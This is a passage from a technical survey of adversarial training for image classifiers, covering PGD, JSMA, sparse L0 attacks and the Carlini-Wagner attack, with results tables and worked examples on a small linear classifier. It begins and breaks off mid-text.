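The gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation, δ*, is also the gradient of the worst loss. A small change in the weights shifts δ*, but this hardly changes the loss because δ* already maximizes it.

The small classifier allows a direct check. Let w = (3, −2, 1) be its coefficients. Within an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the lowest value that an attack can give f is

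w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ − 0.4 − 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|)

At x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the derivatives of this expression with respect to the three coefficients are 0.5 − 0.1, 0.5 + 0.1 and 0.5 − 0.1, or (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), which are the features of the altered input. A developer who holds the altered input constant and differentiates f gets the same three numbers.

The theorem guarantees less when several perturbations tie for the worst loss. Suppose a network has one weight θ, now at 0, and two perturbations give losses of 1 + θ and 1 − θ. The worst loss is 1 + |θ|, which is already at its minimum. If the attack returns the perturbation with loss 1 + θ, training lowers θ to, say, −0.1, and the worst loss rises to 1.1. Mądry and colleagues conclude in their appendix that the gradient at any worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst loss, but this example shows that their conclusion needs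 a unique worst perturbation.

Exact ties between maxima are rare, but near-ties seem to be normal. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The attack reached many different local maxima with very similar losses, about as far apart as random points within the budget. An update against one maximum may therefore do little to lower the loss at another. Even so, their training loss on adversarial examples fell steadily, and PGD's random start lets it find a different maximum for the same image in each epoch.

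Real networks also break the theorem's other assumptions. Common components such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, make the loss non-smooth at some points. Mądry and colleagues disregard this because training almost never lands exactly on such a point. A bigger problem is that PGD finds local maxima and may miss the global one. They argue that a local maximum is the worst point of some smaller set S′ within S, so the update still lowers the worst loss over S′. This does not guarantee protection over the rest of S. In the one-feature example, FGSM returns d = 0.2, and the update lowers the loss there but does not directly lower the higher loss at d = 0.1.

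### The experiments of 2017

Because different maxima had similar losses, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss will find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test this.

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a layer of 1,024 units. With ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered digits but only 6.4% of digits altered by FGSM at a budget of 0.3. The network was then trained at that budget on PGD examples, using 40 steps of size 0.01. The attacks below all had full access to the trained network.

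| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, best of 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, best of 20 starts | 89.3% |
| Targeted attack, 40 steps | 92.7% |
| PGD steps on the Carlini-Wagner loss, 40 steps | 94.0% |
| The same, aiming for high-confidence errors | 93.9% |

PGD training barely reduced the network's accuracy on unmodified images. The researchers found a partial explanation in its first layer, which used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters let a pixel through only if it is brighter than some threshold, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect. That suits MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white, and it probably helps explain why the results on photographs were so much worse. Thresholding was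 not enough by itself. When the researchers built such filters into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test digit.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a residual network (ResNet) in two versions, one simple and one with layers ten times as wide. The budget was 8/255, and the training attack was PGD with seven steps of 2/255 each.

| Network and training | Unaltered | FGSM | FGSM after a small random step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
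|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, which is the label leaking seen on ImageNet. They did slightly worse against PGD than networks with no adversarial training. PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy against 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by about eight percentage points.

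The simple network lost more accuracy, about 13 points, and achieved slightly less robustness. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust classification needs a larger network, because the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole region around each input instead of a single point. Their smallest MNIST network had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. It could learn to classify unaltered digits, but when they trained it against PGD, it gave every digit the same label.

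The conjecture has held up well for the wide CIFAR-10 network. PGD steps on the Carlini-Wagner loss left the network with 46.8% accuracy, slightly higher than its accuracy under 20-step PGD on the ordinary loss. AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered accuracy only to 44.04%.

### What the random start contributes

PGD differs from BIM only in starting from a random point, so comparing networks trained on the two attacks shows how much the random start affects the result. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) made this comparison in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*. They used MNIST (with a budget of 0.3), CIFAR-10 (8/255) and Fashion-MNIST (0.2), a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Within each dataset, both training attacks used the same number and size of steps, and the test attacks used more steps.

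| Dataset | Training attack | Unaltered | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BIM | 99.01% | 96.56% | 93.83% | 94.15% |
| MNIST | PGD | 99.01% | 97.03% | 94.04% | 94.29% |
| Fashion-MNIST | BIM | 86.19% | 78.34% | 69.71% | 70.58% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 87.14% | 75.82% | 64.59% | 69.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 80.83% | 56.32% | 46.77% | 46.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 81.08% | 56.08% | 46.73% | 46.74% |

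On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the random start made almost no difference. On Fashion-MNIST the BIM-trained network was more robust to all three attacks, by about five points against BIM. Liu and colleagues give one figure for each combination and don't report how much it varies between training runs, so the small differences mean little.

They suspect that a random start can add a harmful amount of noise if the steps that follow are too short to undo it. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD training did much worse when they used 30 steps of one thirtieth of the budget. A feature that starts 0.2 below its original value and moves up 30 times by 0.2/30 only returns to that value, so the attack leaves it unaltered. Steps of one tenth of the budget are long enough to cross the whole range, and they improved the result considerably. On CIFAR-10, the steps used by Mądry and colleagues could cover 14/255 in total, nearly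 the full 16/255 from one edge of the budget to the other.

A random start can prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step training. BIM has less need of that protection because it already checks points between the image and the edge of the budget. Random starts are useful in testing, where keeping the best of 20 starts lowered the MNIST network's accuracy against 40-step PGD from 93.2% to 90.4%. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several starts per batch during training, because each image gets a new one in the next epoch.

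### The price of more steps

An attack with K steps needs K forward and backward passes through the network, and the weight update needs one more. Ten-step training therefore needs eleven passes where ordinary training needs one, but it takes only about nine times as much compute, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. One reason is that an attack step takes less compute than a training step, because it needs the gradient only for the input and not for the weights.

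The benefit of extra steps levels off early. Liu and colleagues attacked ordinary and BIM-trained networks using different numbers of steps and dividing the budget equally among the steps. On all three datasets, attacks with about five steps caused nearly as many errors as attacks with 30. They infer that five steps are also enough for training, although the experiment varied the number of steps only when attacking networks that were already trained. The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues fit the same pattern. On the wide network, seven-step PGD caused an error rate of 50.0%, compared with 54.2% for 20-step PGD.

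Liu and colleagues also examined the intermediate examples that BIM produces. Once BIM had taken enough steps to reach the edge of the budget, these examples already caused 80% to 90% as many errors in BIM-trained networks as the final ones did. They therefore spread BIM over several epochs. Their method takes one step per image in each epoch, saves the altered image, and continues from it in the next epoch. After a fixed number of epochs, it starts again from the original image.

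On CIFAR-10 this reduced the training time on one graphics card from about 31 hours to seven and a half. Accuracy against PGD was 43.78%, three points below BIM training, and accuracy on unaltered images was 77.21%, compared with 80.83% for BIM training. They also tested "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times and carries the perturbation from one repetition to the next. Free training took slightly less time but reached only 38.63% against PGD on CIFAR-10, and 0.70% on MNIST. They blame its step size, which was as large as the whole budget.

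The best single-step methods have since become almost as effective as multi-step training. For a developer with enough computing power, the main advantage of multi-step training is now probably reliability, since it is much less prone to catastrophic overfitting and needs no special safeguards against it.

### The leading models in 2026

In July 2026, the highest robust accuracy Bunzel found on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was still 75.28%. The best robust ImageNet model had 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255 and 78.80% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary ImageNet classifier reached 91.0%. Both robust models date from 2024, as do the leaderboard's newest entries.

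The CIFAR-10 record is about 31 points above the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model, but the training attack has hardly changed. The record model is a modified version of a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained to 73.71%. They used PGD with ten steps of 2/255, compared with seven steps of the same size in 2017. The benefit of extra steps levels off early, so the three added steps can explain very little of the improvement.

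Almost everything else about the training was different:

- The network was a WideResNet-94-16, much larger than the one from 2017.
- It trained on 500 million samples, while CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images. Image generators produced seven of every eight.
- The TRADES loss balanced accuracy on original and altered images.
- The final network used a running average of the weights.

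These changes were made together, so the 30 points cannot be divided exactly between them, but some of the effects have been measured separately. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, averaging the weights added about six points for a small PGD-trained network. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the attack fixed and varied the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. Zekai Wang and colleagues had set the previous comparable record in 2023, reaching 70.69% with a network of 267 million weights. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59% by training on more images. More computation accounted for the remaining two points.

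They also fitted a formula for the loss L that remains after training a network with N weights on D images:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

A, B, E, a and b are constants that they estimated from their training runs, and B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. They therefore predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however large the network. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best model. This estimate is extrapolated over almost nine orders of magnitude, so it is very uncertain.

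A limit below 100% is also plausible because some altered images may no longer show their original class. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network, and often failed to recognise the original class. If people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had removed the original object from view or turned it into something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. Three colleagues are a very small sample, but the finding suggests that part of the remaining gap comes from the test images rather than the training.

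Extra data played a much smaller part on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 robust models that Bunzel examined used none. The choice of network seems to matter more. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) tested two adversarially trained ImageNet models against the first of AutoAttack's two PGD attacks. ConvNeXt-L, a recent convolutional design, kept 60.28% accuracy, and a modified WideResNet kept 52.24%. Others had trained both models, so the difference may also reflect the training procedures.

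The last part of both records came from a change made after training. Amini and colleagues took networks that were already adversarially trained and inserted an extra operation before the activation functions. It replaces any value close to its channel's average with the average itself. If the average is 2 and the threshold is 0.1, every value between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2, so small perturbations that stay within this band disappear. The operation raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but it did not make ordinarily trained networks robust.

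Replacing a range of values with a constant also sets the gradient to zero there, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients. They found that the improvement persisted under black-box attacks and that an attack designed for the method reduced it only slightly. But AutoAttack is known to be unreliable for networks that mask gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) combined such networks into randomised ensembles whose estimated AutoAttack scores nearly matched the records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although adaptive attacks reduced their accuracy to almost zero. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks partly to catch such cases. The scores before the modification, 73.71% and 59.56%, are a better guide to what multi-step training itself achieves.

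## Training with JSMA, which changes a few chosen pixels

FGSM and BIM make small changes to every feature, while JSMA changes only a few features, but by as much as their range allows. On a photograph, the result looks like scattered dots of the wrong colour. A network trained only to resist small changes to every feature has not been trained on changes like these, so a defender might want to include them as well.

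### How the attack picks its pixels

JSMA starts from the Jacobian, a table whose entry for feature i and class j is the rate at which the logit Zⱼ changes as the feature xᵢ rises. Papernot and colleagues use logits because converting them to probabilities produces extreme derivatives.

Let t be the class that the attacker wants the network to predict. For each feature, the attack needs two numbers from the Jacobian:

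$$a_i = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Raising feature i is useful if it raises the target's logit (aᵢ is positive) and lowers the other logits in total (bᵢ is negative). A feature that meets both conditions gets the saliency score aᵢ|bᵢ|, and any other feature gets 0. If the attack lowers features instead, aᵢ must be negative and bᵢ positive, and the score is |aᵢ|bᵢ. The attack checks both conditions because logits can all rise together. With probabilities, one condition would be enough, because they sum to 1 and raising the target's probability lowers the total of the others.

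The small classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.4 can be written with two logits, f/2 for the correct label and −f/2 for the target label, without changing its probabilities. The derivatives of the target logit are then (−1.5, 1, −0.5), and those of the correct logit are (1.5, −1, 0.5). The form of JSMA that lowers features gives x₁ a score of 2.25, x₃ a score of 0.25 and x₂ a score of 0, so it lowers x₁. Lowering x₁ by just over 0.2 takes f from 0.6 to just below 0, which changes the label. The perturbation changes only one feature, so its L0 norm is 1, whereas FGSM had to move all three features by just over 0.1.

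On a real network, one change is rarely enough, so JSMA works in a loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Score the features and choose the best.
3. Change the chosen features by a fixed amount θ, and drop any that have reached the edge of their range.
4. Stop if the network predicts the target class, if the allowance of changed features has run out, or if no usable features remain.

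JSMA's search is greedy and never undoes a choice. On handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues set θ to 1, which turns each chosen pixel fully white in one step.

JSMA also chooses pixels in pairs, because very few single pixels meet both sign conditions. In the JSMA paper's example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails one condition, so each scores 0. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which meets both conditions and gives a high score of 26.55. The first pixel raises the target's logit and the second lowers the others, and each outweighs the other's small effect in the wrong direction.

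On MNIST, JSMA reached its target class in 97.1% of attempts when allowed to change up to 14.5% of the pixels. Successful attempts changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Decreasing pixel values instead of increasing them succeeded only 64.7% of the time. Human participants correctly classified about 90% of digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, compared with 95% of unaltered digits. This matters because a defender who trains on altered digits with their original labels needs those labels to still be correct.

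### Stored JSMA examples on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues tried adversarial training briefly in the same paper. They added 18,000 JSMA examples to the MNIST training set, trained a new network and attacked it again. The attack's success rate fell by 7.2%, and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%. They called the result preliminary.

In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran a fuller version with two stronger variants of JSMA. Weighted JSMA (WJSMA) multiplies each rival class's derivative by that class's probability, so classes with near-zero probability have little effect on which pixels the attack changes. Taylor JSMA (TJSMA) also accounts for how far each pixel can still move. A pixel at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, so it scores lower than a darker pixel with the same derivatives.

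For each of the three attacks, Combey and colleagues added 20,000 stored examples to the 60,000 MNIST training images and trained a network on the enlarged set. They then ran all three attacks afresh on each network, trying to make it misclassify every correctly classified test digit as each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives the success rates and, in brackets, the average number of pixels changed in successful attempts.

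| Examples added to training | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.34% (44.6) | 96.98% (38.1) | 98.68% (35.5) |
| JSMA | 77.94% (54.5) | 84.79% (52.7) | 85.08% (52.8) |
| WJSMA | 77.61% (56.3) | 90.05% (52.7) | 92.01% (52.2) |
| TJSMA | 76.42% (54.3) | 86.18% (54.2) | 87.36% (54.5) |

All three networks became somewhat harder to attack, and accuracy on unaltered digits fell only from 99.5% to about 99.3%. Since the attacks were new, the networks had done more than memorise the stored examples. Combey and colleagues judge the networks trained on the two stronger variants best overall, but the network trained on plain JSMA resisted both variants better than those networks did.

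None of the networks was robust in absolute terms. TJSMA failed in about 15% of its attempts on the JSMA-trained network. If an attacker will accept any wrong label, a digit resists only when all nine attempts on it fail, so at most about 15% of the digits can have resisted TJSMA.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Combey and colleagues attacked a second ordinary network, with a slightly lower accuracy of 98.94%, and JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time. JSMA's success rate differed by about nine percentage points between the two ordinary networks, as much as the improvement that seemed to come from the stored JSMA examples. Training several networks on each set would have shown how much of the effect was chance, and training on digits with randomly whitened pixels would have shown whether the choice of pixels mattered.

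Training a network on a fixed set of JSMA examples can show that this makes the attack less efficient, but not how robust the network would become if it were trained on fresh JSMA examples throughout.

### Why fresh examples take too long

Generating fresh examples is slow because JSMA needs a new Jacobian after each pair of pixels it changes. Computing the full Jacobian usually takes one backward pass per class. The saliency score uses only the target class's derivatives and the sum of the other classes' derivatives, so two passes would be enough. Even then, an attack that changes 50 pixels has to repeat those two passes 25 times.

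The search over pairs grows much faster. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs of features. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, estimates that each step on an ImageNet photograph would take 2³⁶ operations, or about 69 billion. Searching over single pixels would avoid this but sharply reduce JSMA's success rate. The paper therefore counts JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image.

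Combey and colleagues measured how long it took to attack 1,000 MNIST digits on one graphics card:

| Attack | Time, one example after another |
|---|---|
| JSMA | 3,964 seconds |
| WJSMA | 3,092 seconds |
| TJSMA | 2,797 seconds |

Processing the examples in large batches cut this to about 250 seconds for all three. If each digit in that run was aimed at all nine wrong classes, as in the other tests, generating one new example for each of the 60,000 training digits would take almost half an hour per epoch, even for this very small network.

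JSMA is slow, though faster than attacks such as the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-10, the JSMA variants WJSMA and TJSMA took about 100 seconds to make nine examples from one image, or 25 seconds in a batch. L0 Carlini-Wagner took about an hour and a half, at least 54 times as long. It changed fewer features, about 25 on average compared with 37 for TJSMA, but at that speed, making one example from each of the 50,000 training images would take almost a year.

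The pair search matters less for inputs with few features, and researchers still use JSMA outside image recognition, as in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025). For images, a defender can also try to repair the input without changing the classifier. In *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018), Zuo, Yang and colleagues looked for isolated pixels with extreme values and filled them in from the surrounding pixels. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on successful JSMA examples from 0% to 96.1%.

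### From JSMA to PGD within a pixel budget

JSMA also changes many more pixels than necessary. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) compared it with their own black-box attack, CornerSearch, which tests extreme colours for each pixel and then tries combinations of the most promising changes. On CIFAR-10, the median number of pixels changed was 47 for JSMA and two for CornerSearch. This may be partly because JSMA has to make the model predict a particular class, while any wrong class is enough for CornerSearch.

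Croce and Hein adapted PGD for training with a fixed L0 budget of k pixels. Their attack, PGD₀, takes a gradient step on the whole image, keeps the k pixels that changed most and restores the others. It doesn't search over pixel pairs and computes one gradient per step, so a developer can run it on every batch.

The tests used 500 CIFAR-10 images and let the attacks change up to ten pixels in each. PGD₀ training raised accuracy against PGD₀ from 7.0% to 54.8%, and accuracy against CornerSearch from 2.2% to 46.0%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.4% to 82.3%. Most of the improvement disappeared in later tests with stronger attacks.

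PGD₀ is weak because the L0 budget isn't convex. In a convex budget, such as L2 or L-infinity, any point on the straight line between two allowed perturbations is also allowed. With an L0 budget of one pixel, the perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), changes two pixels and exceeds the budget. An attack that moves in small steps therefore can't pass gradually from one choice of pixels to another.

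PGD₀ can get stuck on the small classifier. Suppose it may change only one feature, and a random start has raised x₂ by 0.2. The gradient is largest for x₁, so a small step might lower x₁ by 0.03, raise x₂ by another 0.02 and lower x₃ by 0.01. The attack keeps only the largest total change, which is still the one to x₂, and restores the other two features. This happens at every step, so the attack ends with x₂ at 1 and f at −0.4, although lowering x₁ to 0 would have brought f down to −0.9.

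Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, avoid this by separating where the attack changes the image from how much it changes each pixel:

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

Here p holds a possible change for every pixel, m is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The attack updates p with gradient-sign steps, as BIM does. It also keeps a running score for every pixel and sets m to 1 for the pixels with the highest scores. A pixel outside the mask keeps its score from step to step, so it can gradually overtake one inside. If the attack is failing and the mask has stopped changing, the attack resets the scores to random values.

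Zhong and Liu trained CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of this attack. They tested the networks with Sparse-AutoAttack, allowing up to 20 changed pixels. Sparse-AutoAttack combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a black-box random search. The Sparse-PGD column below gives the lower of each network's two accuracies against those versions.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
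|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD₀ | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| PGD₀ with TRADES | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

PGD₀ training protected the networks against PGD₀ and almost no other attack. Sparse-PGD training did far better, but some of the improvement may come from the training budget, which Zhong and Liu set at 120 pixels, six times the budget in the test.

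Even the best networks in the table show a warning sign of gradient masking, since a black-box search fools them more often than a white-box attack does. Zhong and Liu acknowledge this, which is why they include Sparse-RS in their test. The scores could still fall as attacks improve, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) has already introduced another attack for measuring robustness to sparse changes. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a different kind of defence for those who need a guarantee. It classifies many randomly masked copies of an input and takes a majority vote, so a few altered pixels can change only a limited number of votes.

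### Why single-step L0 training collapses

On a 100-class version of ImageNet, Sparse-PGD training with 20 attack steps per batch took 325 hours on one graphics card. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried to replace the 20 steps with one. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 36.2% to 0.0%.

The failure resembles the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training but has a different cause. An FGSM-trained network that has collapsed often misclassifies an image after a smaller step in the same direction. Zhong and colleagues ran the equivalent test, scaling down the single-step perturbations of a collapsed network. Accuracy was 77.5% on unaltered images and 90.4% at full strength, and never fell below 69.1% in between. Sparse-AutoAttack, which can choose other pixels, reduced accuracy to zero. The single step had changed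 the wrong pixels, so methods that adjust the size of the changes, or align gradients as GradAlign does, were not enough.

The L0 budget also makes the weight updates less stable, because a small change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to an entirely different set of pixels. Zhong and colleagues proved a bound on how abruptly the gradient for the weights can change, and the bound grows with the distance between the old and new worst perturbations. On CIFAR-10, that L2 distance is at most about 3.5 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, but it can reach almost 27 with an L0 budget of 120 pixels, or 360 features.

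Their measurements support this. With an L0 budget of a single pixel, the loss curved more sharply as the weights changed than it did with the usual L1, L2 or L-infinity budgets. In one experiment, even training with a 20-step attack collapsed unless the attack stopped as soon as it fooled the network. JSMA has the same stopping rule, but uses it to limit how many pixels it changes.

Zhong and colleagues made the loss smoother in two ways. They blended the correct labels with the network's own predictions, so that a picture of a cat might be labeled 90% cat and 10% dog. They also mixed the loss on altered images with the loss on the originals. The blended labels alone raised single-step robust accuracy to 29.3%, while mixing the losses raised it only to 2.6%. Combining both and adding random noise to the images, as in N-FGSM, raised it to 63.0% in 50 minutes.

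Twenty-step training with the same additions reached 65.5% robust accuracy in five hours and 22 minutes. The twenty-step and single-step networks both classified about 82% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.8% for the earlier Sparse-PGD network trained with TRADES. The earlier network's robust accuracy was 61.7%, almost the same as the single-step network's, so the main drawback of the faster method is lower accuracy on ordinary images.

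## Training with Carlini-Wagner, which optimises for the smallest change

The Carlini-Wagner attack takes thousands of gradient steps on a single input to find the smallest perturbation it can. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced it as a test of defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another network. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every image. Its ideas have entered adversarial training mostly through faster attacks that borrow from it, although a defender choosing by strength alone might well pick the original.

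### Trading size against error

Gradient descent can't work directly with the condition that the label must change, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no slope. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a penalty. The L2 version of their attack minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\max\bigl(m(x'),\,-\kappa\bigr)$$

where x′ is the altered input, m is the logit margin, and c and κ (kappa) are settings of the attack. In an untargeted attack, the margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the other logits:

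$$m(x') = Z_y(x') - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i(x')$$

An untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack uses the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. This difference is positive while the model's label is correct and negative once it is wrong. A targeted attack uses the highest logit among the classes other than the target, minus the target's logit.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties, and cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, did worst. Its slope averaged about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later on, when the size of the perturbation had almost no effect on the search. Logits change almost linearly between the two points, so a single c can work throughout.

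The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping can strand the search, because a pixel that has gone far beyond 1 has no slope leading back. Carlini and Wagner instead search over an unrestricted variable w for each pixel and set

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$$

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x′ is always valid. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88, and even a w of 10 gives a value below 1.

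On the small classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.4, the margin is f itself, because the two logits are f/2 and −f/2. With κ = 0, the attack minimises ‖δ‖² + c max(f, 0). As long as f is positive, the minimum lies at

$$\delta = -\tfrac{c}{2}(3,\,-2,\,1)$$

which lowers f by (c/2)(9 + 4 + 1) = 7c. Lowering f from 0.6 to 0 therefore takes a c of at least 0.6/7, or about 0.0857. The altered input is then about (0.371, 0.586, 0.457), at a distance of 0.6/√14 ≈ 0.160 from the original. No shorter perturbation reaches the boundary. (FGSM, moving every feature by 0.1, reaches it at a distance of 0.173.) With c = 0.05, the attack would stop at f = 0.25 and leave the label unchanged.

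A value of c above 0.0857 gives the same answer here, because the penalty stops falling at the boundary. On a real network, a large c makes the first steps move quickly towards any wrong label and end up farther from the original input than necessary. The right value isn't known in advance, so the attack searches for the smallest c that works, with a complete run of gradient descent for each value it tries. If it starts at 0.01 and multiplies c by ten after each failure, it first succeeds on the small classifier at 0.1. It then tries midpoints, failing at 0.055 and 0.0775 as it closes in on 0.0857.

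The setting κ controls how wrong the network has to be. With κ = 0.3, the penalty keeps falling until f reaches −0.3, so the attack needs a c of at least 0.9/7 ≈ 0.129 and a perturbation of length 0.241. The correct label then has a probability of about 43%. With κ = 0, the example is almost on the boundary, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a slight further change may undo the misclassification. Even rounding the pixels to 8-bit values can weaken the attack, and Carlini and Wagner restored the misclassification where necessary by changing one pixel value at a time. Attackers often raise κ when they want examples to transfer to another network.

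The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, and after each run it freezes one feature so that later runs can't change it. To choose the feature, it estimates how much each one contributed by multiplying the feature's change by the slope of the penalty, then picks the one that contributed least. On the small classifier, x₁, x₂ and x₃ contribute about 0.39, 0.17 and 0.04 to lowering f, so the attack freezes x₃, then x₂, and ends by lowering x₁ alone by 0.2. JSMA reaches the same answer by starting with an empty set and adding features.

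In the L-infinity version, penalising only the largest change works badly because the gradient acts on one feature at a time. If two features have changes of nearly equal size, the search alternates between them, shrinking one while the other grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth after each success, until the attack can no longer keep all changes below it.

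### A day of computation for one epoch

When Carlini and Wagner compared penalties, their attack tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. A common lighter setting tries nine values, for up to 90,000 steps. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) measured that setting on a small CIFAR-10 network in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Runs could stop early, so the attack averaged 36,009 gradients per image, and 1,000 images took 1,793 seconds on one graphics card.

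At that rate, attacking all 50,000 training images once would take 1.8 billion gradients and about 25 hours. Thirty epochs would take a month, for a network much smaller than those researchers normally train to be robust. Ten-step PGD could make about 3,600 examples with the gradients that Carlini-Wagner uses for one.

Running the attack with fewer steps makes it less effective. Rony and colleagues used a single fixed c and at most 100 steps, after tuning the attack's settings for each dataset. The average perturbation grew by 12% on CIFAR-10 but more than doubled on ImageNet. One reason is that no single c suits every image. On MNIST, the best values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than ordinary ones. A value of c fixed at the start of training might therefore be too small later.

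### Retraining on stored examples

There is little evidence on training directly with Carlini-Wagner examples. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tested retraining on stored examples, which takes less computation. On CIFAR-10, the attack initially fooled the network on every image. After retraining on the original training data plus 50,000 adversarial images, the network correctly classified 90.8% of 10,000 other adversarial images from the same attack.

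The attack still succeeded when it was run again on the retrained network. On TinyImageNet, the retrained network correctly classified 71.3% of the stored adversarial test images, almost the same as its 72.42% on unaltered images, but a new attack fooled it as often as before. According to the paper, this is because the new attack follows the retrained network's gradients.

This experiment shows that accuracy on stored examples can be almost worthless as a measure of robustness. Retraining may still have helped, because the Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit on perturbation size. It can keep enlarging the perturbation until the label changes, so a success rate near 100% is normal even on a robust network. It would be more informative to check whether the second attack needed larger perturbations than the first. The experiment also doesn't test generating fresh examples throughout training,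 which is very difficult because the attack requires so much computation.

### The margin loss inside PGD

The logit margin is much easier to use for training than the whole attack. A developer can keep PGD's budget, steps and clipping, and replace cross-entropy with the negative of the margin. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) writes this loss as

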